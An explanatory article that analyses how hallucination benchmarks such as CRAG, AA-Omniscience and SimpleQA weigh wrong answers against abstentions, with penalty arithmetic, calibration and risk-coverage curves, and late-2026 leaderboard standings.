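Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only if this expression is positive, which happens when

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. To set it to a chosen value *t*, a developer can use a wrong-answer penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*).

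| Wrong-answer penalty | Break-even confidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Any guess is worth making |
| 1/3 | 25% | A random choice among four options neither gains nor loses |
| 1 | 50% | An answer must be more likely right than wrong |
| 3 | 75% | Three correct answers make up for one wrong one |
| 9 | 90% | Nine correct answers make up for one wrong one |

Plain accuracy is the first row.

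### CRAG and the Omniscience Index

In CRAG, the 2024 benchmark of search and answering, Yang and colleagues give 1 point for a fully correct answer, 0.5 for a useful answer with minor errors, 0 for no answer and −1 for a wrong answer. They call the average "truthfulness". The half point slightly lowers the break-even confidence. If an answer has a 40% chance of being fully correct, a 15% chance of having minor errors and a 45% chance of being wrong, its expected score is 0.025, slightly more than the 0 for abstaining.

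On CRAG, supplying GPT-4 Turbo with five web pages slightly raised its accuracy, but the penalty for the extra wrong answers lowered its score from 20.0 to 7.7. ChatGPT Plus and Meta's system scored almost the same because ChatGPT Plus gained about 9 points more from correct and nearly correct answers but lost 9 points more for wrong ones.

AA-Omniscience has the same penalty. With *c* correct answers, *p* partly correct ones, *i* wrong ones and *a* abstentions, Jackson and colleagues define the Omniscience Index as

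100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

Artificial Analysis now also calls this the Net Score. It runs from −100 to 100, and a partly correct answer counts the same as an abstention. Jackson and colleagues adapted the formula from a suggestion by Wei and colleagues, who did not specify the size of the penalty.

A model that declined every question would score 0. In November 2025 that would have put it in fourth place, because only three of the 36 tested models scored above 0. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation but consider it unlikely to matter in practice, because every tested model attempted at least 42% of the questions and all but one attempted at least 65%.

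### How accuracy rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models still produce confident falsehoods partly because abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a one in 365 chance of earning a point, so over thousands of such questions, guessing will probably earn it some points.

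Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and which models to release. Several known methods reduce hallucination, but those that make a model abstain more usually also make it answer fewer questions correctly, which lowers its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination benchmarks will achieve little while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing.

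"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine graded replies as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest part of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a hallucination may still score higher than an abstention.

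Ten benchmarks are a small selection, and the argument fits some of them better than others. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, which depends little on what the model knows. One of the four leaderboards also belongs to a larger collection that includes BBQ, where "unknown" is often the correct answer. But these ten were influential, and laboratories reported results on many of them when they released new models.

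OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the paper, illustrates the problem with two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. The last column is arithmetic:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, with 2 more correct answers per 100 questions, but it also gave 49 more wrong ones. It therefore ranks lower if the score deducts more than 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) for each wrong answer.

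The argument shows that accuracy rewards guessing, but not how much of the hallucination in current models results from that reward. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini after o4-mini even though the newer model was less accurate on this test, so accuracy evidently wasn't decisive. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations alongside scoring. One is a proof that no computable model can avoid false output on every possible input. The other is that training on human ratings favours agreeable replies, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. Changing the benchmarks would not remove that preference. In its article, OpenAI disputes that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can always abstain, but a model that avoids them this way has to leave some questions unanswered.

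### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. For example, the instructions could be to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (Their preprint lists the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some university entrance exams in India penalize wrong answers this way, as the American SAT once did, and state the rule in their instructions.

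Comparisons between models are fairer when the models are told the penalty for a wrong answer. Otherwise, a model that abstains often scores better under a high penalty and one that rarely abstains scores better under a low penalty, even if both can answer the same questions correctly and judge their own answers equally well. A model that is told the penalty can adjust how often it abstains, so the same model could in principle do best at every penalty. Benchmark designers also don't have to agree on the right penalty, which depends on the use, since an invented weight limit for an elevator does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym.

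The other half of the proposal is to apply such rules to established benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. A model would then score lower for proposing a faulty repair than for abstaining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried the idea on SimpleQA. They wanted to know whether different scores would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers are consistent, and abstains if they are not. Each cell below gives the average score without the safeguard and then with it:

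| Model | Rule not stated, penalty 0 | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

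The safeguard lowers every model's ordinary accuracy (the first column), but accuracy alone doesn't show how much the safeguard reduces wrong answers. The first two columns imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%.

The safeguard improves the score in the other three columns, but the third is not quite a fair test of it. When the rule stated that there was no penalty, the researchers replaced the safeguard with one that picked the better of two answers and never abstained, so the gains there come from the second attempt. The second column shows that the safeguard improves the score under a penalty even if the model isn't told about it. Telling the model about the penalty improves scores without any safeguard, such as from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5.

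Stating that there was no penalty also reversed the order of two small models by accuracy:

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, rule not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, rule not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told there is no penalty | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told there is no penalty | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

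GPT-5-mini could answer slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini but had been declining to answer many of them. When it guessed instead, it gave 5.8 more correct answers and 55.9 more wrong answers per 100 questions. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the answers it had been withholding were right, so most of its abstentions were justified at any wrong-answer penalty above roughly 0.1.

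### Whether models follow a stated penalty

The proposal works only if models respond to the size of the penalty. In the *Nature* experiment, the four large models abstained more as the stated penalty rose from 0 to 9, with one exception, but they still abstained too little. Without the safeguard, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

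*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several other experiments with less encouraging results. In RiskEval, by Wang and colleagues, abstention hardly changed with the stated penalty. Kim and Jung found that an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. An instruction could also account for GPT-5-mini's drop in abstentions from 63% to 1.5%, regardless of the scoring, because the rule for a penalty of 0 also told the model to make its best guess. Testing a version that stated only the points would help separate the effect of the instruction from that of the scoring.

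The response is weak even though models can have some sense of when they are wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) derived GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers, then adjusted it to match how often the answers were right. On separate questions, error rates fell steadily as confidence rose, with a correlation of −0.97 across groups of questions. The same measure was the best predictor of when GPT-4o would abstain, although the researchers had stated no threshold. In RiskEval, results improved when researchers applied the threshold themselves to the confidence that models had expressed in words. Models may therefore have useful information about their own errors but fail to compare it with the threshold in the prompt. In an earlier experiment with multiple-choice questions, models chose better when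 the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

Training has not clearly taught models to follow a stated confidence target. The natural method is to vary the target *t* during training, include it in the prompt and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a model trained this way with reinforcement learning ignored the target, and another that was given the penalty responded only weakly. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which tries to train a single model to handle all targets, describes two possible explanations for these failures. Mixing many targets may make the training signal too noisy, or one model may lack the capacity to handle every penalty. If the second explanation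 is right, Kalai and colleagues were too optimistic to suggest that one model could be best at all penalties.

They also acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a model should be, so a test with a stated penalty measures how well a model follows a rule it will seldom receive in practice. A test without a stated penalty is closer to ordinary use, where the model has to judge for itself how much harm a mistake would do.

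### SimpleQA's F-score

SimpleQA's combined score has no explicit penalty. *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark of hallucination, describes it as the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model answers correctly. If a model attempts *A* of *N* questions and gets *c* right, these two shares are *c*/*N* and *c*/*A*. The harmonic mean of two numbers is twice their product divided by their sum, which simplifies here to

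*F* = 2*c* / (*N* + *A*).

This form shows when a guess pays. One more attempt always adds 1 to the denominator, and with probability *p* it adds 2 to the numerator. The expected new score is therefore

(2*c* + 2*p*) / (*N* + *A* + 1),

which exceeds *F* only if 2*p* is greater than *F*. The break-even confidence is *F*/2.

| F-score | Break-even confidence | Equivalent wrong-answer penalty |
|---|---|---|
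| 20% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 100% | 50% | 1 |

The F-score thus penalizes wrong answers lightly, especially for weak models. A model with a score of 20% raises its score by giving answers that are wrong 85% of the time instead of abstaining. The penalty is as harsh as CRAG's only for a model that gets everything right, and is otherwise milder.

GPT-5-mini's results fit the formula. Without a stated rule, its F-score was 23.4%, which gives a break-even confidence of 11.7%. When it gave the answers it had withheld, only about 9% were right. This was below the break-even level, so its F-score fell as expected, to 22.0%, while its accuracy rose.

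Oddly, whether a model should answer a question to maximize its F-score depends on its results on all the other questions. Suppose two models each assign a 30% probability to their answer being correct. The one with an F-score of 40% should answer and the one with 80% should abstain, although an answer from either would carry the same risk for the user.

### How the penalty decides the ranking

A model that gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than another ranks higher at every penalty *k*. If it gives more of both, the ranking depends on *k*, and the two models tie when *k* equals the number of extra correct answers divided by the number of extra wrong ones.

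Two leading models on AA-Omniscience v1.1 are in this position. On its page of 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon, at its high setting, an index of 54 and an AA hallucination rate of 11%. It gives Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum setting, an index of 46 and an accuracy of 68%. The index is the percentage of replies that are correct minus the percentage that are wrong, so 22% of Claude Fable 5.1's replies were wrong. The AA hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the replies that are not correct, so Gemini 4 Carbon's two figures imply that about 59% of its replies were correct and 5% wrong.

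Per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 therefore gave about 9.4 more correct answers and 17.4 more wrong ones. The scores tie at *k* = 9.4/17.4 = 0.54. Because the published figures are rounded, the true value could be between about 0.48 and 0.60.

| Wrong-answer penalty | Gemini 4 Carbon (arithmetic) | Claude Fable 5.1 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 0.54 | 56 | 56 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
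| 9 | 18 | −130 |

On these figures, Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who loses little by a wrong answer, perhaps because a colleague checks every reply. Gemini 4 Carbon is better if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a correct one. The two would have almost the same F-score, about 72% leaving out partly correct answers, because an F-score at that level is equivalent to a penalty of 0.56, which is close to that threshold.

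The table scores the same replies under different penalties. It doesn't show how the models would score if they knew the penalty, because the benchmark's prompt doesn't state one. If Claude Fable 5.1 were told that it would lose 9 points for a wrong answer, it might well decline to answer many of the questions it got wrong.

### The weighting in Intelligence Index v5.0

Artificial Analysis also uses AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, which averages nine evaluations of knowledge, coding, science and office work. In version 5.0, Artificial Analysis doesn't use the Net Score for this. Accuracy counts for 10% of the whole index, and 1 minus the AA hallucination rate counts for another 5%. With accuracy *A* and hallucination rate *H*, AA-Omniscience contributes

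10*A* + 5(1 − *H*)

points out of a possible 15. None of the other eight evaluations has a scoring rule that lists abstentions separately, so the 5% is the only explicit reward for admitting ignorance in the index.

The break-even confidence again depends on the model's other replies. Suppose a model answers one more question out of *N* instead of abstaining:

- A correct answer raises *A* by 1/*N*. It also takes an abstention out of the replies that were not correct, which raises *H* by about *H*/(*N*(1 − *A*)).
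- A wrong answer leaves *A* unchanged and raises *H* by 1/(*N*(1 − *A*)).

Weighting these changes by their probabilities and setting the expected gain to zero gives a break-even confidence of

1 / (3 − 2*A* − *H*).

| Accuracy | Hallucination rate of 20% | Hallucination rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 56% |
| 60% | 63% | 83% |
| 80% | 83% | Over 100% |

An accurate model has few replies that are not correct, so each extra wrong answer raises its hallucination rate by more. The index therefore rewards more caution in more accurate models, as the F-score does, but with the index the confidence threshold for answering can be far above 50%.

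If the threshold is over 100%, even an answer that is certain to be correct lowers the score. Claude Fable 5.1 seems to be just past this point. Its 68 correct answers, 22 wrong answers and 10 other replies per 100 questions contribute 8.36 points. If one of those 10 were an abstention and became a correct answer, accuracy would rise to 69%, but the hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31, and the contribution would fall to 8.35. The change is tiny, and rounding in the published figures could reverse it, but a score should not fall when a model answers one more question correctly. The Net Score doesn't have this fault, because an extra correct answer always adds the same amount.

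With these weights, Gemini 4 Carbon gets 10.3 of the 15 points. A model that declined every question would get 5, the same as one that answered every question and got half of them right. These two models would also tie under a penalty of 1.

### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve describes a model at every level of caution, unlike a score with one penalty, which describes it at only one. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, researchers make the model answer every question and record its confidence in each answer. They then discard the least confident answers step by step, recalculating the risk each time.

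A hypothetical model answers 100 questions. It is 95% confident in 40 answers, of which 38 are right; 70% confident in 20, of which 14 are right; and 20% confident in the other 40, of which 8 are right.

| Answers kept | Coverage | Risk | Score, *k* = 0 | Score, *k* = 1 | Score, *k* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 95% | 40% | 5% | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| Confidence of 70% or more | 60% | 13% | 52 | 44 | −20 |
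| All | 100% | 40% | 60 | 20 | −300 |

The best row is different for each penalty and matches the break-even rule. At a penalty of 1, for example, the model should give only the answers in which it is more than 50% confident. A user who knows how harmful a wrong answer would be can choose a point on the curve, and a developer can compare two models at the same coverage. If one model's curve lies below another's at every level of coverage, that model is better at every penalty.

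The curve requires an answer and a confidence value for every question, including those the model would otherwise decline. An ordinary benchmark result, which counts correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, gives only one point on the curve. Researchers can obtain confidence values from the probabilities a model assigns to its words (which some companies don't reveal), by asking the model for a percentage, or by repeating the question and counting how often the same answer comes back. These methods can rank the same answers differently, so the curve depends on the method as well as the model.

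### Calibration error

The curve depends only on the order of the confidence values. If the invented model's confidence in its three groups of answers were 95%, 90% and 60%, the curve would stay the same, but the model would be overconfident. At a penalty of 1, it would give all 100 answers, because each confidence value is above 50%, and would score 20 instead of 44.

Calibration error measures this overconfidence. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, usually weighted by group size. With the inflated values, the gaps are 0, 20 and 40 points, and the weighted average is 20 points. With the original values, the weighted average is 0.

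A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The invented model is right 60% of the time, so if its confidence were 60% for every answer, its calibration error would be 0, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and in mid-2025 most models had calibration errors above 70%. Kalai and colleagues give two reasons why calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, although a user who ignores the stated confidence will still be misled. A model that is always right but states 0% confidence has the largest possible error, even though it never hallucinates. These cases are extreme, but they show that calibration error measures how well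 a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, not whether it chooses to answer.

Kalai and colleagues prefer to test the decision to answer or abstain directly, by running a benchmark with several stated penalties for wrong answers and comparing the wrong answers and abstentions at each. They call good performance on this test behavioural calibration. The test doesn't need confidence values, so it works with any model that accepts a prompt. However, the model must follow the stated rule, and each additional penalty requires another run of the benchmark. Their experiment with four models on SimpleQA cost $2,779.

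## How models score in late 2026

When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, the best Omniscience Index was 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. A year later it was 54. Greater knowledge explains only part of the rise, because some models also abstain more than their predecessors did, and the two scores come from different sets of questions.

### A year of AA-Omniscience

| Date | Version | Highest index | Highest accuracy |
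|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% |
| Later in November 2025 | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro, 13 | Gemini 3 Pro, 53% |
| 24 April 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% |
| 16 September 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% |
| 1 November 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% |

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The April and September figures come from the leaderboard that accompanies the paper by Jackson and colleagues. In April, Claude Opus 4.7 was second with an index of 26, and GPT-5.5 was third with 20. Gemini 3 Pro is the only model in the table that led on both measures at once.

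The last row isn't comparable with the earlier ones because it uses version 1.1, which has different and harder questions. Most models score lower on it, but Claude Fable 5.1's index rose from 43 on version 1 in September to 46 on version 1.1 in November. The model was presumably the same both times, so the three extra points reflect the change of test. Because some models went up and most went down, adding a fixed amount doesn't convert a score from one version to the other. The ten-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's 44 and Gemini 4 Carbon's 54 therefore doesn't measure progress over time.

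The grading has changed too. The original grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* names GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as the grader for version 1.1. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the grading of several tests, including AA-Omniscience, and reported slightly higher scores as a result. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on version 1 was 53% in November 2025 and 56% in the April listing, so differences of a few points between dates may come from the procedure, but the rise from 4.8 to 44 on version 1 is far too large to explain this way.

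### The leaders on version 1.1

Artificial Analysis highlights only the top three models on each measure, but the missing figures follow from the others, at least as limits. An asterisk marks the results of this arithmetic:

| Model and setting | Net Score (index) | Accuracy | AA hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 54 | 59%* | 11% | 5* |
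| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 48 | At most 66%* | At most 53%* | At most 18* |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 46 | 68% | 69%* | 22* |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | At most 46* | At most 49%* | 4% | At most 4* |

Claude Opus 5.5 has the third-highest accuracy, 66%, at a setting other than max, so its accuracy at max can't be higher than 66%. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate is so low that it would have one of the three highest Net Scores if it answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly. It doesn't have one, so its accuracy is at most about 49%.

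Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 reached similar scores, but Claude Fable 5.1 declined or only partly answered about 10 of every 100 questions, compared with 36 for Carbon.

With 3,000 questions, sampling error is about ±2 points for Carbon's Net Score and ±3 for each of the two Claude models. Carbon's lead is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the two-point gap between the Claude models could be. A question-by-question comparison might still show a real difference between them.

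These standings were out of date by the middle of the month. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 now has the highest accuracy on version 1.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest. High accuracy alone doesn't mean that either has a higher Net Score than Carbon.

### A press figure of 4.2%

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a much lower rate for Carbon than the 11% in the table. It cites version 1.1 as updated on 7 November and describes 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly.

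One possible explanation is a different denominator. Carbon's wrong answers make up a much smaller share of all questions than of the replies that were not correct. Allowing for rounding, they make up between 4.3% and 4.8% of all questions, which is close to 4.2% but still above it.

More likely, the article names the wrong model. Gemini 4 Argon's published rate is 4%, which matches 4.2% after rounding, and its accuracy could be between 45% and 49%, as the description requires. If it is, Carbon can't have the lowest rate in that group under either denominator, because Argon's wrong answers are only about 2% of all questions. A change in Carbon's result between 1 and 7 November would also explain the figure, but its rate would have had to fall by more than half in six days.

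Voss does confuse denominators elsewhere in the same article, which cites Stanford's AI Index for the claim that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions. On the April leaderboard, 22% is the AA hallucination rate of a version of Grok 4.20, and that rate excludes the questions the model answered correctly. If the model got 40% right, for example, its wrong answers would be about 13% of all questions.

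At least on this benchmark, Argon fits the description of the model least likely to hallucinate better than Carbon does. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives that description to Carbon, which has the highest Net Score, but that score also rewards knowledge.

### Knowing more or abstaining more

The Net Score can rise because a model answers more questions correctly or because it gives fewer wrong answers to the rest. If *A* is accuracy and *H* the AA hallucination rate, both written as fractions, the Net Score is

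100 × (*A* − *H*(1 − *A*)).

When an old model with *A*₀ and *H*₀ gives way to a new one with *A*₁ and *H*₁, the score changes by

100 × [(1 + *H*₀)(*A*₁ − *A*₀) + (*H*₀ − *H*₁)(1 − *A*₁)].

The first part is what the score would have gained if accuracy had risen and the hallucination rate had stayed the same. The second is the effect of the changed rate on the questions that the new model still fails to answer correctly. The table applies this to three pairs of models on version 1:

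| Models | Accuracy | AA hallucination rate | Points from accuracy | Points from the hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% to about 55% | 88% to about 50% | +4 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | About 58% to 62% | 92% to 51% | +8 | +16 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1 | 36% to 67% | 49% to 73% | +46 | −8 |

For the Gemini models, the lower hallucination rate explains most or all of the gain. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to the newer model. Together with the newer model's index of 33, this implies an accuracy of about 55%, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 53% and the 56% in the April listing. But wrong answers fell from about 41 to 22 per 100 questions.

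The two OpenAI models improved in both ways. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% at the max setting while accuracy rose by 4 points. It adds that some other models have lowered their rates but lost accuracy. The table's accuracy figures are estimates based on the September listing, in which GPT-6 Astra at max can't have scored above 43. If its accuracy was below 62%, the fall in the hallucination rate accounts for even more of the gain.

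The Claude models improved by gaining knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 31 more questions correctly per 100 than Claude 4.1 Opus and gave about 7 fewer wrong answers. Its hallucination rate still went up, because its abstentions and partly correct answers fell much faster, from about 33 to 9 per 100. The two models were released more than a year apart, with several others in between, so the comparison can't show the effect of any one change in training.

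The split describes the score but not its causes, since learning new facts can also change the hallucination rate. For the OpenAI pair, turning four wrong answers per 100 questions into correct ones would have lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate only from 92% to 91%, so nearly all the fall to 51% must come from abstentions or partly correct answers.

### A model that almost always abstains

In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest AA hallucination rate on the leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues, at 1%. It is a very small model, with about a billion parameters, judging by its name. It gave a wrong answer to about one in every 100 questions that it didn't answer fully correctly. It must have abstained on nearly all the others, apart from any it answered partly correctly.

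The leaderboard's summary doesn't give the model's accuracy, but a model of this size can't have learned many facts that only experts know. Two invented results show what a rate of 1% could look like:

| Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net Score | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 96 | 2 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 98 | 0 | 50% |

In either case, a user would get almost nothing from the model. Even its few answers might be unreliable, since half of them could be wrong at a rate of 1%. Yet a Net Score of 2 would have placed at least fourth at the November 2025 launch.

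MiniCPM5-1B almost certainly attempts far fewer questions than any model Jackson and colleagues tested at the launch. The grader also counts empty replies as abstentions, so its abstention rate doesn't show that the model recognises what it doesn't know, or even that it wrote "I don't know" each time.

Gemini 4 Argon's similar 4% may mean something quite different. If Argon answers 45% to 49% of the questions correctly, as the press description suggests, only about one in 20 of its answers is wrong.

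### Model size

The Decoder reports that accuracy on AA-Omniscience correlates strongly with model size, and researchers at Artificial Analysis took Gemini 3 Pro's high accuracy as a sign that it is a very large model. This is plausible because a larger model can store more facts, but better training data can also raise accuracy. The company's charts of score against size cover only open-weight models, whose developers publish parameter counts, so they don't show Gemini 3 Pro's size.

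The hallucination rate doesn't follow size in the same way, since both small and large models have low rates, with very different accuracies. In September, the three lowest rates belonged to MiniCPM5-1B and two models whose names indicate 3 billion and 39 billion parameters, all small by 2026 standards. On version 1.1, the two lowest belong to Google's leading models.

Training choices seem to matter more than size. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash all had a rate of 88%, although Gemini 3 Pro was much more accurate than its predecessor. The rate then fell to about 50% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while accuracy hardly changed. If size determined the rate, it would probably differ between Pro and Flash and stay about the same from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro. Google hasn't disclosed the models' sizes, so this is suggestive evidence at best.

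### General ability

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index gives a rough measure of general ability. Tom's Hardware gives the scores on version 5 of that index:

| Model | Intelligence Index | AA-Omniscience accuracy | AA-Omniscience Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 59% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | At most 66% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49 | 68% | 46 |

The most accurate of the three models on factual questions has by far the lowest score for general ability. The models rank in the same order by Net Score and by Intelligence Index, partly because AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index. By the published weights, AA-Omniscience accounts for about 2 of the 10 index points between Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1. The other 8 come from tests that mostly have little to do with recalling facts or admitting ignorance.

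The models released in November are consistent with a closer relation between knowledge and ability. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on the Intelligence Index, AA-Omniscience accuracy and HLE-Diamond, a revised selection of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. These are only a few models, all near the top, and a relation that holds across all models can easily disappear within such a narrow group.

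General ability doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47 on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, only 6 points below the two leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Yet its hallucination rate was 92%, so it abstained on at most 8% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Its successor scored 6 points higher in general ability, and its hallucination rate was 41 points lower. Two reasoning models abstained less on unanswerable questions than the ordinary models they were trained from, which also suggests that abstention needs separate attention in training.

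### Developers' own tests

Companies also test their models before release and describe the results in a system card, a technical document about a model's abilities and risks. Each company chooses the questions and settings for its tests and decides which results to publish.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on an internal hallucination benchmark. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the model's system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI carried out its evaluations. Readers outside OpenAI need such details, including the denominator, to interpret a hallucination rate.

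OpenAI also noted in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the scores are the best results from any of the model's reasoning settings. On a test of abstention, this practice would be misleading if a company chose the best setting separately for each measure, because no single setting might achieve both the reported accuracy and the reported hallucination rate. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 had its highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1 at the xhigh setting but its highest Net Score at max.

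Google claims that Gemini 4 Carbon is more transparent and honest, based partly on a related test for "unsupported claims", according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*. Fewer unsupported claims could result from more knowledge, more abstention or shorter replies. Telling these causes apart requires at least the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

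An accuracy figure alone doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions. Google earlier reported that Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified right. When Kalai and colleagues ran the model on the original SimpleQA, it got a similar 71% right, and their scores imply that it answered about 28% wrongly and abstained on only 1%. In 2025, OpenAI did publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for two of its small models on SimpleQA.

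## Whether scores predict behaviour outside the test

Gemini 4 Carbon leads on AA-Omniscience v1.1, which consists of short, difficult questions that each have one answer. Most people also use models for other tasks. They paste in contracts, ask for long explanations, have a model respond on a company's behalf, or repeat a question a week later. The benchmark's developers chose difficult questions, so its error rates don't carry over to everyday ones. The ranking would still be useful if the models that do well on the benchmark also did well at these other tasks.

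### From one kind of abstention to another

A model that declines a factual question when it is unsure may still answer a question that has no answer. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Benedikt Wagner tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters for both kinds of abstention. He gave most of them 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset. For each question he recorded the model's confidence, taken from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, and its internal activity just before it replied.

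He then trained simple classifiers to separate correct from wrong answers and answerable from unanswerable questions. Such classifiers are often called probes when they read a model's internal activity. The table gives the range of results across the five models. Each figure is the probability that the classifier ranks a random case from one group above a random case from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

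| Information given to the classifier | Correct or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Internal activity | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Confidence was a fair guide to whether an answer was right. But it was a poor guide to whether a question had an answer, because it was about as high on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones that the model got wrong. The probe for answerability hardly distinguished correct from wrong answers. A separate probe could predict correctness from internal activity, and did so fairly well in the three largest models.

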